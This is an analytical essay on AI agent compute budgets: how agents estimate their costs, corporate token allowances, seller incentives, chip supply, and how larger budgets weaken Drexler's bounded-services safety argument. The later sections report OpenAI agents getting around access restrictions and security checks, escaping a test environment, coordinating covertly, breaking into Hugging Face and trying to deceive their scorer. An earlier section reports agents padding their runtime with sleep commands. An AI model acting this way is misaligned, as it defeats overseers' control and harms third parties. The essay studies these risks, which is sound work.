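A cap at the full value of the result does worst here, because the principal pays for most of the job and then abandons it. Unlike the rule alone, though, it limits the loss on any single job to $100. The $60 cap works better in this case, but it would also end a job that needed only $40 more, giving up a $100 result that would have cost $70 in total. Doubling the estimates has the same drawback if the agent's estimate is right. Both policies help only if agents tend to underestimate their costs.

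### How well agents predict their own costs

Agents tend to underestimate the tokens they need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models estimate their token use on 500 software repairs before doing the work. The models could inspect the code before estimating. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model underestimated its use overall.

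Some of this error is unavoidable because token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, though a factor of two was more typical when one model repeated a task. Estimating also costs money. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, while those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. Experts' difficulty ratings weren't a good substitute, because 6.7% of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour.

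Bai and colleagues also found that when an agent repeated a task, its success rate stopped rising with cost beyond a middling level. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. An agent that has far exceeded its estimate may therefore be stuck, and its chance of finishing with another $50 could be lower than it was at the start.

Rereading probably explains part of the underestimation. In the 200-pass run, the first 100 passes read about 10 million tokens and the last 100 read about 30 million. An agent that stops halfway and asks for the same number of tokens it has already used will get a third of what it needs to finish. With caching, the error is smaller in dollars, since the first half costs about $4 on Opus 5.5 and the second about $8.

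Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a separate forecasting program that accounts for this. It predicts how many calls remain and how much history each part of the run will add, and it revises the forecast after every call without further calls to a language model. On a set of repeated tasks, the agents gave ranges meant to contain the final token count 90% of the time, but those ranges contained only 52.7% of the counts. TokenCast's ranges contained 82.0%.

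Before a run began, TokenCast's estimates were slightly worse on average than those of the best competing method, but after the agent had made some calls, TokenCast's errors were 27.8% smaller. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, budgets based on TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed budgets and let the same share of runs finish. This is a good reason to review a budget partway through a job, though the principal still needs to limit the total to avoid the $140 outcome.

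Agents' own estimates don't reliably improve as they work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more of the budget it would need or to say that the task was impossible. In every combination of model and task, estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

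The models' pessimistic forecasts were more useful than their optimistic ones. Stopping each run as soon as the model reported that the task was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A principal could reasonably accept an agent's report that it can't finish but be skeptical when it claims to need only a little more budget.

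These studies mostly used models from before the summer of 2026, and some of Lin and colleagues' tasks had budgets of only a few thousand tokens. Newer models may estimate better, particularly if companies train them to. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on one puzzle, its accuracy at judging whether the task was feasible rose from about 25% to about 90%, but the ranges it predicted for resource use still missed the true figure more than half the time.

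### Estimates of time

Agents tend to overestimate how long a task will take, though they underestimate the tokens it will use. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that the estimates they gave before a task were five to ten times too long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, also found that newer models mostly overestimated how long they would take. The models may be repeating how long people say such work takes, since they learned from human-written text. Agents would then request too much if their principal sets limits in hours and too little if the limits are in tokens.

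Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks. They gave three agents 222 tasks and told them to work for anywhere from about a minute to 60 hours. The only limit on the agents was a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for that task. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for a task was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long.

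An agent can run for the requested time without doing useful work for all of it. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. A user who asked for an hour of improvements and got an hour-long run might conclude that the agent needed the whole hour, and so set the next budget too high.

The same ability could help an agent work around its limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to figure out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

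### What nobody has counted

These studies measure how accurately agents predict their costs, but none records how often working agents ask for more budget or how often people agree. The closest data are Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops. Requests for approval account for 11% of stops, but they concern particular actions, not money or time. People could be refusing most budget extensions or granting nearly all of them.

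A useful record would include every request for a larger budget, with the original cap, the amount already spent, the extra amount requested and the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing. It would also show whether a person or a program answered, how long the answer took, and the job's final cost. The data should include jobs that never reached their caps, because without them nobody could calculate how often agents need more.

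Anthropic's session caps already produce much of this, because its system logs each pause and the developer's software sends each increase. The log wouldn't show whether the increases were worth paying for, which depends on what would have happened without them. Researchers could find out by paying to continue a random sample of jobs that were refused an increase, much as *Agent in a Bottle* let stopped runs continue.

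### Company allowances

Companies have begun to give people budgets to divide among their agents. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, did this after 32,000 of its employees started using agents. According to Inc. Russia, its president and product chief, Jeetu Patel, feared overspending because the company didn't know how many tokens it would need. Cisco now gives each manager a token budget and tracks use with an app, and managers can switch off agents that aren't producing a return.

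People Matters' *Every one of Cisco's 90,000 employees now has an AI agent* describes another control, Cisco software that sends each request to the model it rates most effective and efficient. Ordinary questions therefore don't go to the most expensive models, which makes a manager's budget last longer without an increase.

Cisco also made a large exception. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* reports that Patel gave one engineer unlimited tokens to rewrite 98% of the company's old code within 24 months. By the rule for extensions, a very valuable result can justify a very large budget. But an unlimited budget never triggers a review of whether the job still makes sense, so Cisco has to rely on other reviews. The engineer gave himself four weeks to prove the approach, and that deadline could serve as one.

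Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, set its AI token budgets by role. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reports that the monthly amounts apply to staff in sales, customer success and services, and that a pilot team spent less than its budget. A 200-pass run on Opus 5.5 costs about $12, so $100 pays for eight runs a month and $1,000 pays for about four every working day. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than twice the top monthly budget in a single day in October. Salespeople need far less computation than AI researchers, so the pilot team may have underspent only because its cap was well above what its members wanted.

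Meta reportedly did the reverse and rewarded token use. According to theahura, the company tied performance evaluations to the number of tokens each person used, and a friend who worked there kept two agents talking to each other all day to raise her total. He argues that executives at such companies knowingly accepted waste to get reluctant staff to try the tools. By June 2026, he says, companies had mostly dropped these incentives and were withdrawing unlimited budgets as costs rose. This is weak evidence of how widespread the practice was, because it comes from one blogger who advises companies on using AI, and part of it is second-hand.

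The rule for granting extensions stops working when employees have a target for token use, because they then gain from a run even if its result is worthless. An allowance that employees lose if they don't spend it could have a similar but weaker effect.

Some executives think companies should set no caps at all. Cohen (2026) argues in *Our AI agent experience*, a Fortune opinion piece, that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but can't recover from being left behind. The argument has some merit, since a company can learn from a failed run what agents are able to do, and the value of that lesson belongs in *V*. But it supports a generous cap better than no cap. A company can recover next quarter only if it notices the overspending, and in some of Khan's cases the people paying noticed only after a program had retried the same failing step until the bill reached thousands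 of dollars.

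## Commercial pressure for larger budgets, and what holds them down

Whether a seller wants agents to run longer depends on how it charges. A company that sells tokens earns more when an agent overspends, at the customer's expense. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra token raises the company's costs without adding to its income.

### Charging by the token

Anthropic charges mostly by the token. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, before selling shares to the public. According to a news account that Freedom Bunker reposted, the filing shows that $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use rather than subscriptions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to remain the substantial majority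 of revenue.

Most of Anthropic's revenue growth seems to come from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after accounting for those who left. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at about 13 times that of the same months of 2025. If the two figures are comparable, roughly two thirds of the revenue comes from customers Anthropic had a year ago. Longer runs could explain some of the increase in spending per customer, but so could more runs or more staff using the tools.

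Extra use is also profitable. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. That probably includes training new models, so another dollar's worth of tokens probably costs well under 55 cents to supply.

Competition limits how much a seller can profit from waste. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and any of them could move work to a rival that finishes the same jobs for less. Anthropic cut the price of rereading for Opus 5.5, so it earns less from each existing run, but it can earn more overall if customers respond with more and longer runs.

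Anthropic also has bills to pay whether or not customers use more. Mint reports that the company has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. The Indian Express notes that AI companies must book much of their computing capacity years before they know how much customers will use. Booked computers cost nearly as much unused as busy, so companies have a strong reason to encourage customers to run agents for longer.

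### Charging by the month

A 200-pass run on Opus 5.5 costs about $12 at list prices. If serving it costs the seller half that, a customer who pays $20 a month becomes unprofitable on the fourth such run in a month. The seller can cap use, switch the customer to a smaller model, or raise the fee.

SpaceX ran into this problem with Grok Bot, its always-on agent. On 1 November 2026, after some users had used up their weekly allowances days early, Elon Musk told them that the "cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue."

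Billing by use would move the cost of long runs to the customer. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who expects subscriptions to disappear as Claude's users give it more work. Customers would then have to cap runs themselves, because the seller would have no reason to.

### What buyers would give up to keep their agents

For its November report, OpenAI asked staff in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its headcount. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people responded.

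If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the second answer means that 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, a gain of about two thirds per person. The answer about computing implies a gain of about 43%. Both gains are large for a tool this new, but much smaller than the 11-fold rise in the running time of OpenAI's agents between May and October.

At $120 an hour, the rate for the engineers in METR's comparison, a two-thirds gain is worth about $640 a day. That is less than the $2,400 of tokens, at list prices, that OpenAI's median researcher used each day in October. The gain might still cover the cost for OpenAI, because its researchers are probably worth far more than $120 an hour to it and its own computing costs less than list price. But the survey question was hypothetical, and the people who answered it don't pay the bill, didn't have to give anything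 up, and work for a company that sells the product.

Other firms have moved more cautiously. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, about 15% said their companies used several agents in a large-scale, coordinated way. Another 43% said their companies were expanding their use of agents, and 42% said theirs were testing a small number. Companies expanded mostly where tasks were repetitive, mistakes had minor consequences and savings came quickly, as in customer support and IT. This work mainly suits services with a limited scope and doesn't require agents that run for days.

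Demand for long tasks is growing quickly from a small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This share doesn't measure how often users made such requests or how many succeeded.

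Businesses are also choosing more expensive models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, so the share going to the large models grew about 2.5-fold. Departments tended to switch faster if the new models were better at their work, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments and could easily be due to chance.

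### Gwern's argument that agents beat tools

In 2016 the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that economic competition favors AI systems that act. He was responding to a safety proposal for "Tool AIs", which would only classify, predict or advise, while a person approved and carried out every action. Its supporters hoped to get the benefits of a very capable system without the danger of one that acts by itself.

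Gwern's first objection is that the person becomes the bottleneck. For example, an agent finished the five-hour job of moving a log-in system to a new library in 250 passes and 40 minutes. If an engineer spent two minutes considering each of the 250 actions, supervision alone would take more than eight hours, and the engineer would do better to write the code without help. A competitor who let the agent act without that supervision would finish in about 40 minutes.

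His second objection is that a system that can't act will also be less intelligent. Finding a good answer takes many small choices, such as which data to look at, which program to run, what to remember and how long to keep computing. A system that learns to make those choices well will answer better than one that only processes what it is given, even if the customer only wants advice. Users of tools would then lose to users of agents on quality of thinking as well as speed, so an industry that agreed to build only tools would face constant pressure to break the agreement.

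The second objection was more contentious. Critics reply that current models get most of their ability from training on a fixed body of text, which involves no action, so a huge passive model could do the hard thinking for a simpler agent. Both sides can find support in how companies now build models, because training on text is the largest stage and reinforcement learning is behind much of the recent progress. AISI's results also fit Gwern's argument, since large budgets helped most where agents could act and see the result.

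*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a simpler reason for the same outcome, saying that companies make AI systems act because users want it and it makes business sense. This reason holds even if agents are no more intelligent than tools, as long as they are more useful to the people who pay for them.

### The always-on agents of 2026

Five large companies released always-on agents for ordinary users in 2026, which Gwern's argument predicts they would try to do. Each company restricted access, according to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*, a Wall Street Journal story from November. The start-up Instinct offers a similar agent free, but only by invitation.

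| Company | Agent | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse | Anyone in the United States, free, with paid plans for heavier use |
| OpenAI | Dots | Subscribers paying at least $100 a month |
| Google | Gemini Spark | Trusted testers at first, then subscribers to its more expensive plans |
| SpaceX | Grok Bot | Subscribers paying at least $30 a month |
| Anthropic | Claude Duet | Subscribers paying at least $20 a month |

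Cost is the main reason for the restrictions. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta hadn't launched Muse worldwide because it is "very compute-intensive to run." Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its files and programs between tasks. A Deutsche Bank analyst estimated the capital cost at $25 to $50 per user. Vals AI, which tests AI models, estimated that a heavy user of the free version could cost Meta more than $50 a month.

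That is cheap compared with the value of the time an agent might save. An agent that costs $50 a month would pay for itself by saving 25 minutes a month for an engineer who costs $120 an hour, or two hours for someone who earns $25 an hour. Businesses should therefore be willing to pay the full cost of an agent that works. Meta has a harder problem because it wants an audience of consumers who pay nothing, so it covers the cost with advertising. Zuckerberg hopes eventually to take a small cut of users' transactions, which would give Meta a reason to fund long runs that end in a purchase.

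Inside OpenAI, staff can use agents without paying for them. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work there, while use outside the company was lower and more uneven. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* puts internal adoption at nearly 98%, up from about 40% in August 2025, and notes that every figure comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The contrast supports Gwern's argument in cases where computing is free to the user and people trust the system with their work, but it doesn't separate the effect of price from that of working at an AI company.

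Shopping is the clearest case so far where an agent didn't succeed. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. It scaled the feature back in March 2026 and moved purchases to retailers' apps and websites. Several people involved told Modern Retail that the program hadn't driven sales. But according to Adobe Analytics, shoppers who clicked a link from an AI chatbot or browser on Black Friday 2026 bought something 68% more often than other visitors. In those cases the AI only gave advice, and the shopper made the purchase. These shoppers may already have decided to buy, but the difference is at least some evidence that advice can be worth a lot where approval takes one click. Gwern's bottleneck matters when a person has 250 decisions to approve, but a purchase involves only one.

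Companies selling agents expect the cost of running them to fall. Zuckerberg said Meta should improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year, which would cut a $50 monthly cost to less than $5. OpenAI is trying to run Dots on Terra, a smaller model, and Google built a new platform for its agents. If these efforts succeed, companies can offer the same agents to more people or give existing users longer runs. They have mostly talked about reaching more people.

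### Rising use and flat spending

The optimistic case for sellers of tokens relies on the Jevons paradox, in which a price cut raises use so much that total spending goes up. It is named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Ramp has data on how American businesses responded when tokens became cheaper, and its co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that the paradox had broken down over the previous two months, though he allowed that this might be temporary.

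| Period in 2026 | Token spending on Ramp | Use and price |
|---|---|---|
| July | Up 42% | – |
| August and September together | Up 1.5% | Use kept rising |
| October | Up 1.65% on September | Average price per token down 21% |
| Week ending 15 November | Up 12% on a month earlier | Use up 27% |

Spending equals price times use, so October's figures imply that businesses used about 29% more tokens than in September, which almost exactly offset the fall in price. In the November week, increased use more than offset the lower price, but one week is weak evidence of a new trend.

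The average price of a token can fall without any seller cutting prices, because cheap, cached text makes up a larger share of longer runs. At Opus 5.5's prices, a 50-pass run of the kind priced earlier costs about $1.50 and reads 2.55 million tokens, or 58 cents per million. A 200-pass run costs about 30 cents per million. A company that switched entirely from the shorter runs to the longer ones would pay about half as much per token but eight times as much per run. So some of the 41% fall in Ramp's average price between March and early September may reflect longer runs, along with the price war among AI companies.

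Ramp says the top 1% of spenders account for roughly 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending per employee in this group fell from $7,976 to $7,205 in August, then rose to a record $10,199 in October. If the same firms, with the same number of staff, had spent 42% more in October than in August, total spending should have risen by about a third, far more than Ramp reports. The top 1% in October was therefore probably a somewhat different set of firms, perhaps smaller ones with very high spending per person.

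At $10,199 a month, these firms spend about $122,000 a year on AI for each employee, or half the annual cost of an engineer at $120 an hour. They can raise that spending only a few more times unless agents replace colleagues or bring in new revenue. The median firm on Ramp spent about $16 per employee in October, so it has far more room to increase its budget, but even a hundredfold increase would have little effect on total demand.

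Anthropic's growth also slowed. Sacra puts its revenue at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter, so the slowdown seems partly due to customers switching sellers. Forrester says in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations have pulled back because of the cost of usage-based billing. It also expects public investors to push Anthropic to make its coding agent cheaper to run before making it more capable.

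### Chips, money and voters

Companies can raise compute budgets only if enough computers are built to supply them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Asher Spector, whose start-up Flapping Airplanes works on efficiency, told the Journal that if demand for agents grew a hundredfold, nobody could build a hundred times as much computing capacity to meet it.

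The average price on Ramp fell despite the shortage, which would normally push prices up. This may be partly because sellers ration access. Limiting a product to invited users, setting weekly allowances or launching in only one country holds down demand without raising the price per token. Better chips and more efficient ways to reread cached text also let sellers serve more tokens from the same data centers.

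Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. All of these companies except Microsoft now spend more on this than their operations bring in, so they need outside money. Investors have also become choosier about AI companies. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, already cut from a planned $30 billion. Companies that subsidise long runs depend on investors to fund the subsidy.

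Local opposition to data centers is a newer limit. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) described protests in August over electricity prices, water and the environment. In November American voters approved moratoriums on data centers, and several candidates for governor who had campaigned against data centers won in key states. Executives at Meta and OpenAI said afterwards that they expected building to become harder. This matters worldwide because, by Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has more than 70% of global AI computing.

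The votes probably won't reduce capacity much in 2027, since companies already have hundreds of major data centers under construction. They could reduce it more around the end of the decade, if the moratoriums last and companies can't build elsewhere. Companies might also respond by installing better chips in existing buildings.

### If October's growth continued for a year

OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent computing in October than in September, valued at list prices. Twelve months of growth at that rate would multiply the median researcher's spending by about 327 (1.62¹²), to some $785,000 of tokens a day. Spending at the 90th percentile rose 105% in the month, and twelve months at that rate would multiply it by about 5,500, to $127 million a day.

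Growth at the median has already slowed a little. In early October, Emberson estimated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' spending had recently been doubling about monthly. A rise of 62% a month means doubling about every six weeks. Some of the rise may come from researchers switching to models with higher list prices, which increases spending without a matching increase in computation.

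Supply grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's latest estimate, by Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is that the total capacity of all AI chips sold so far to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The estimate compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, according to a Russian account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI models a typical agent request, with 262,000 tokens of cached history and about 1,000 new tokens, and estimates how many such requests each chip could serve at once. Because this work depends heavily on memory, capacity for agents grew faster than peak computing speed, which rose 2.6-fold.

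| Measure of supply | Growth per year | Time to grow 327-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 6.3 years |
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 4.8 years |
| Capacity to run agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 3.8 years |

The first row uses the estimate from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), and the second uses the one from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). Even the fastest-growing measure would take nearly four years to match one year of growth at October's rate.

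The 4.6-fold rate probably won't last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If that ratio held, growth in total capacity would fall towards 3.3-fold as newer chips made up more of the total. The next generation of chips also offers a smaller gain. By Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 can run about eight times as many agent requests as its older H200, while the VR200 can run about 2.2 times as many as the GB300. These are theoretical capacities, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved about half of its estimated throughput.

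Supply could still grow faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### The average user and the favoured few

The computing available to the average user grows with total capacity and with the share of it that goes to agents, and shrinks as more people use agents:

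growth in average budget = growth in capacity × growth in agents' share ÷ growth in users

If capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold in a year, agents' share of it rises by half and the number of users doubles, the average budget grows about 3.5-fold. If users grow faster than capacity, the average falls. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity grows about 2.1-fold in six months, while Codex's active users grew more than fivefold over the first half of 2026. If users had grown that fast across the whole market, the average budget would have fallen by more than half unless agents took over capacity from training or chatbots. But Codex is only one product, and some of its users came from other products.

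Budgets measured in work can grow faster than budgets measured in computation, because better software and smaller models get more done with the same chips. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Some of that fall comes from better hardware, which the capacity estimates already count, so multiplying the rate of cost decline by the rate of capacity growth would count the hardware gains twice.

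A small group can grow faster than the average for a while by taking a larger share of the total. The table assumes that total capacity grows 4.6-fold over the year.

| Group's share of capacity at the start | Growth in the group's use | Group's share after a year | Growth left for everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 327 times | 7% | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 327 times | 71% | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 10 times | 43% | 3.3 times |
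| 20% | 327 times | Impossible: 14 times total capacity | – |

A group that starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity could sustain October's growth for a year with little effect on other users. A group that starts with a hundredth would be using most of the world's capacity after a year of that growth. The firms that already dominate spending can't pull away from the average quickly. If Ramp's top 1% used 80% of capacity, their use could grow at most 5.75-fold in a year, even if everybody else stopped using AI.

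Cost would probably limit OpenAI's researchers before chip supply did. At list prices, half of them use at least $2,400 of computing a day and a tenth use at least $23,000, so the average is at least $3,260. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $815 million a year for every thousand researchers. A 327-fold increase would bring that to about $266 billion, more than twice the $105 billion in revenue that OpenAI has told investors to expect in 2027. Even at its lower internal cost, OpenAI would have to take computing away from paying customers for its own staff.

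## What larger budgets do to the safety argument from bounded services

The argument that AI services are safe because they do limited jobs comes mainly from K. Eric Drexler, and it depends on limits that customers are now raising. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of tokens each day, which would pay for translating about 125,000 pages at Claude Opus 5.5's prices. An agent with even a small part of that budget could do things nobody asked for.

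### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected developers to automate tasks one by one, including AI research tasks, until they could supply a service for almost anything people wanted. He argued against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals, but his model includes agents that are stable and have a defined task. For example, a coding agent that moves a log-in system to a new library and then stops would count as a service.

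Translation is his main example. A translator might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its goal doesn't extend beyond translating the sentence it is given, however intelligent it is.

Drexler built on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The other is that many different goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals. Drexler pointed out that the second idea applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Pursuing these subgoals in a limited task would waste resources, and developers optimising a system for cost would remove the waste.

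The argument has four premises:

1. The task has a specified end, and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards success.
2. Instrumental subgoals cost time and computation at the start and pay off later.
3. The budget stays small, so the task ends before the payoff could cover the cost.
4. Developers count the use of resources against the system, so detours that don't pay lower its score.

If all four hold, the system has little reason to pursue instrumental subgoals and little room to do it.

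The premise that budgets stay small is stronger than what Drexler wrote. He said that competitive systems "must deliver results in bounded times and with bounded resources." LessWrong's wiki entry *AI Services (CAIS)* similarly defines a service by bounded results, resources and time. A limit of 100 million tokens is also a bound, so Drexler's text supports the claim that a service will stop but doesn't guarantee that it will stop soon.

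He also expected optimisation to remove abilities that a task didn't need, so that an efficient translator could never plan a vehicle's route. Companies have instead built general models that translate, write code and look for security flaws. A model's other abilities are therefore available during any job, so its safety depends more on the limits on each run.

### When a detour starts to pay

Suppose a job needs *W* tokens of work. The agent could first spend *D* tokens getting something useful, such as access to a faster computer, which would then save a fraction *s* of the work. The detour pays if

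*s* × *W* > *D*

If the detour takes one million tokens and saves 10% of the work, it reduces the total only on jobs of more than 10 million tokens. Translating a page takes about 1,600 tokens, so the detour would use far more than the job itself. The log-in job takes about 40 million, so the agent would use one million tokens to save four million. The agent's goal is equally limited in both cases. This is the simplest form of the argument that growing budgets undo the protection, and it applies whether the agent asks for the access or takes it without permission.

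The premise that resource use is penalized can also fail while budgets stay capped. The standard training method that Wu and colleagues describe rewards correct answers and does not penalize tokens used within the limit. An agent trained this way has no reason to save tokens, so any detour that raises its chance of success is worth taking. If the task is impossible as stated, a detour may be the only way to get the reward.

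Drexler anticipated part of this problem. He recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answered that practical tasks come with limits on cost and time. He also warned that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop unintended risky behavior.

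### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model designed to work alone for very long periods did things in ordinary use that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI had given some staff access to the model, which had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and took about an hour to find a way around the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI says earlier models had given up at this point. The company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

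In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

The more serious incident happened that same month, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

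OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

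The agents were mainly trying to pass their tests. Within hours, they found a way to produce the answer to any of them. But they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

This fits Minsky's example better than it fits the idea that the agents had lasting ambitions. Each test had a narrow goal, and the agents pursued it by acquiring access and influence far beyond what the test called for. Some even risked failing their own tests to get information for the group, which an agent concerned only with its own task wouldn't do.

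### Why the agents did it

OpenAI gives two reasons to think that the length of a run matters. A model that works for longer gets more attempts to get past a barrier. OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training the model to remember them made it follow them for longer. An agent can break a rule it has forgotten without pursuing any instrumental subgoal, so Drexler's premises don't protect against this.

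The comparison with earlier models is better evidence about training than about budgets. If the earlier models had the same budget when they gave up, a larger one wouldn't have made them continue. An hour also isn't extremely long for a run. In Jellyfish's data on Claude Code, more than one turn in a thousand lasted longer, so a time limit short enough to prevent the GitHub post would also have stopped some ordinary work.

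The number of agents mattered a lot in the Hugging Face case. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, one success also helps all the others. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. But the model that posted to GitHub did so without a large group, so the number of agents can't explain both incidents.

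Training probably explains much of why the agents tried to break in. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in traces the behavior to training runs in May. In one, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get around the restriction. Over the following weeks, agents in training exchanged messages and some got internet access. Agents trained during that period found a new way to communicate in July.

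This evidence doesn't show that training rewarded the behavior, because the agents might have worked out the approach without seeing it before. METR's investigation didn't cover the training runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior.

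Weak containment explains how the agents succeeded. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders linked it to the tests but decided they didn't need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Better containment might have prevented the break-in, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

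Faulty tasks also appear to be a cause of the incidents. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tests that were unintentionally impossible to pass. The blocked spreadsheet task in May was similar.

Faulty tasks make large budgets riskier. An agent that can't finish its task may keep going until it reaches its limit, so raising the limit mostly gives more time to stuck agents, which have the strongest reason to cheat. Suppose 90% of runs finish after five million tokens and the other 10% have impossible tasks and use their whole budget. With a limit of 10 million tokens, stuck agents use about 18% of all tokens. With a limit of 100 million, they use about 69%.

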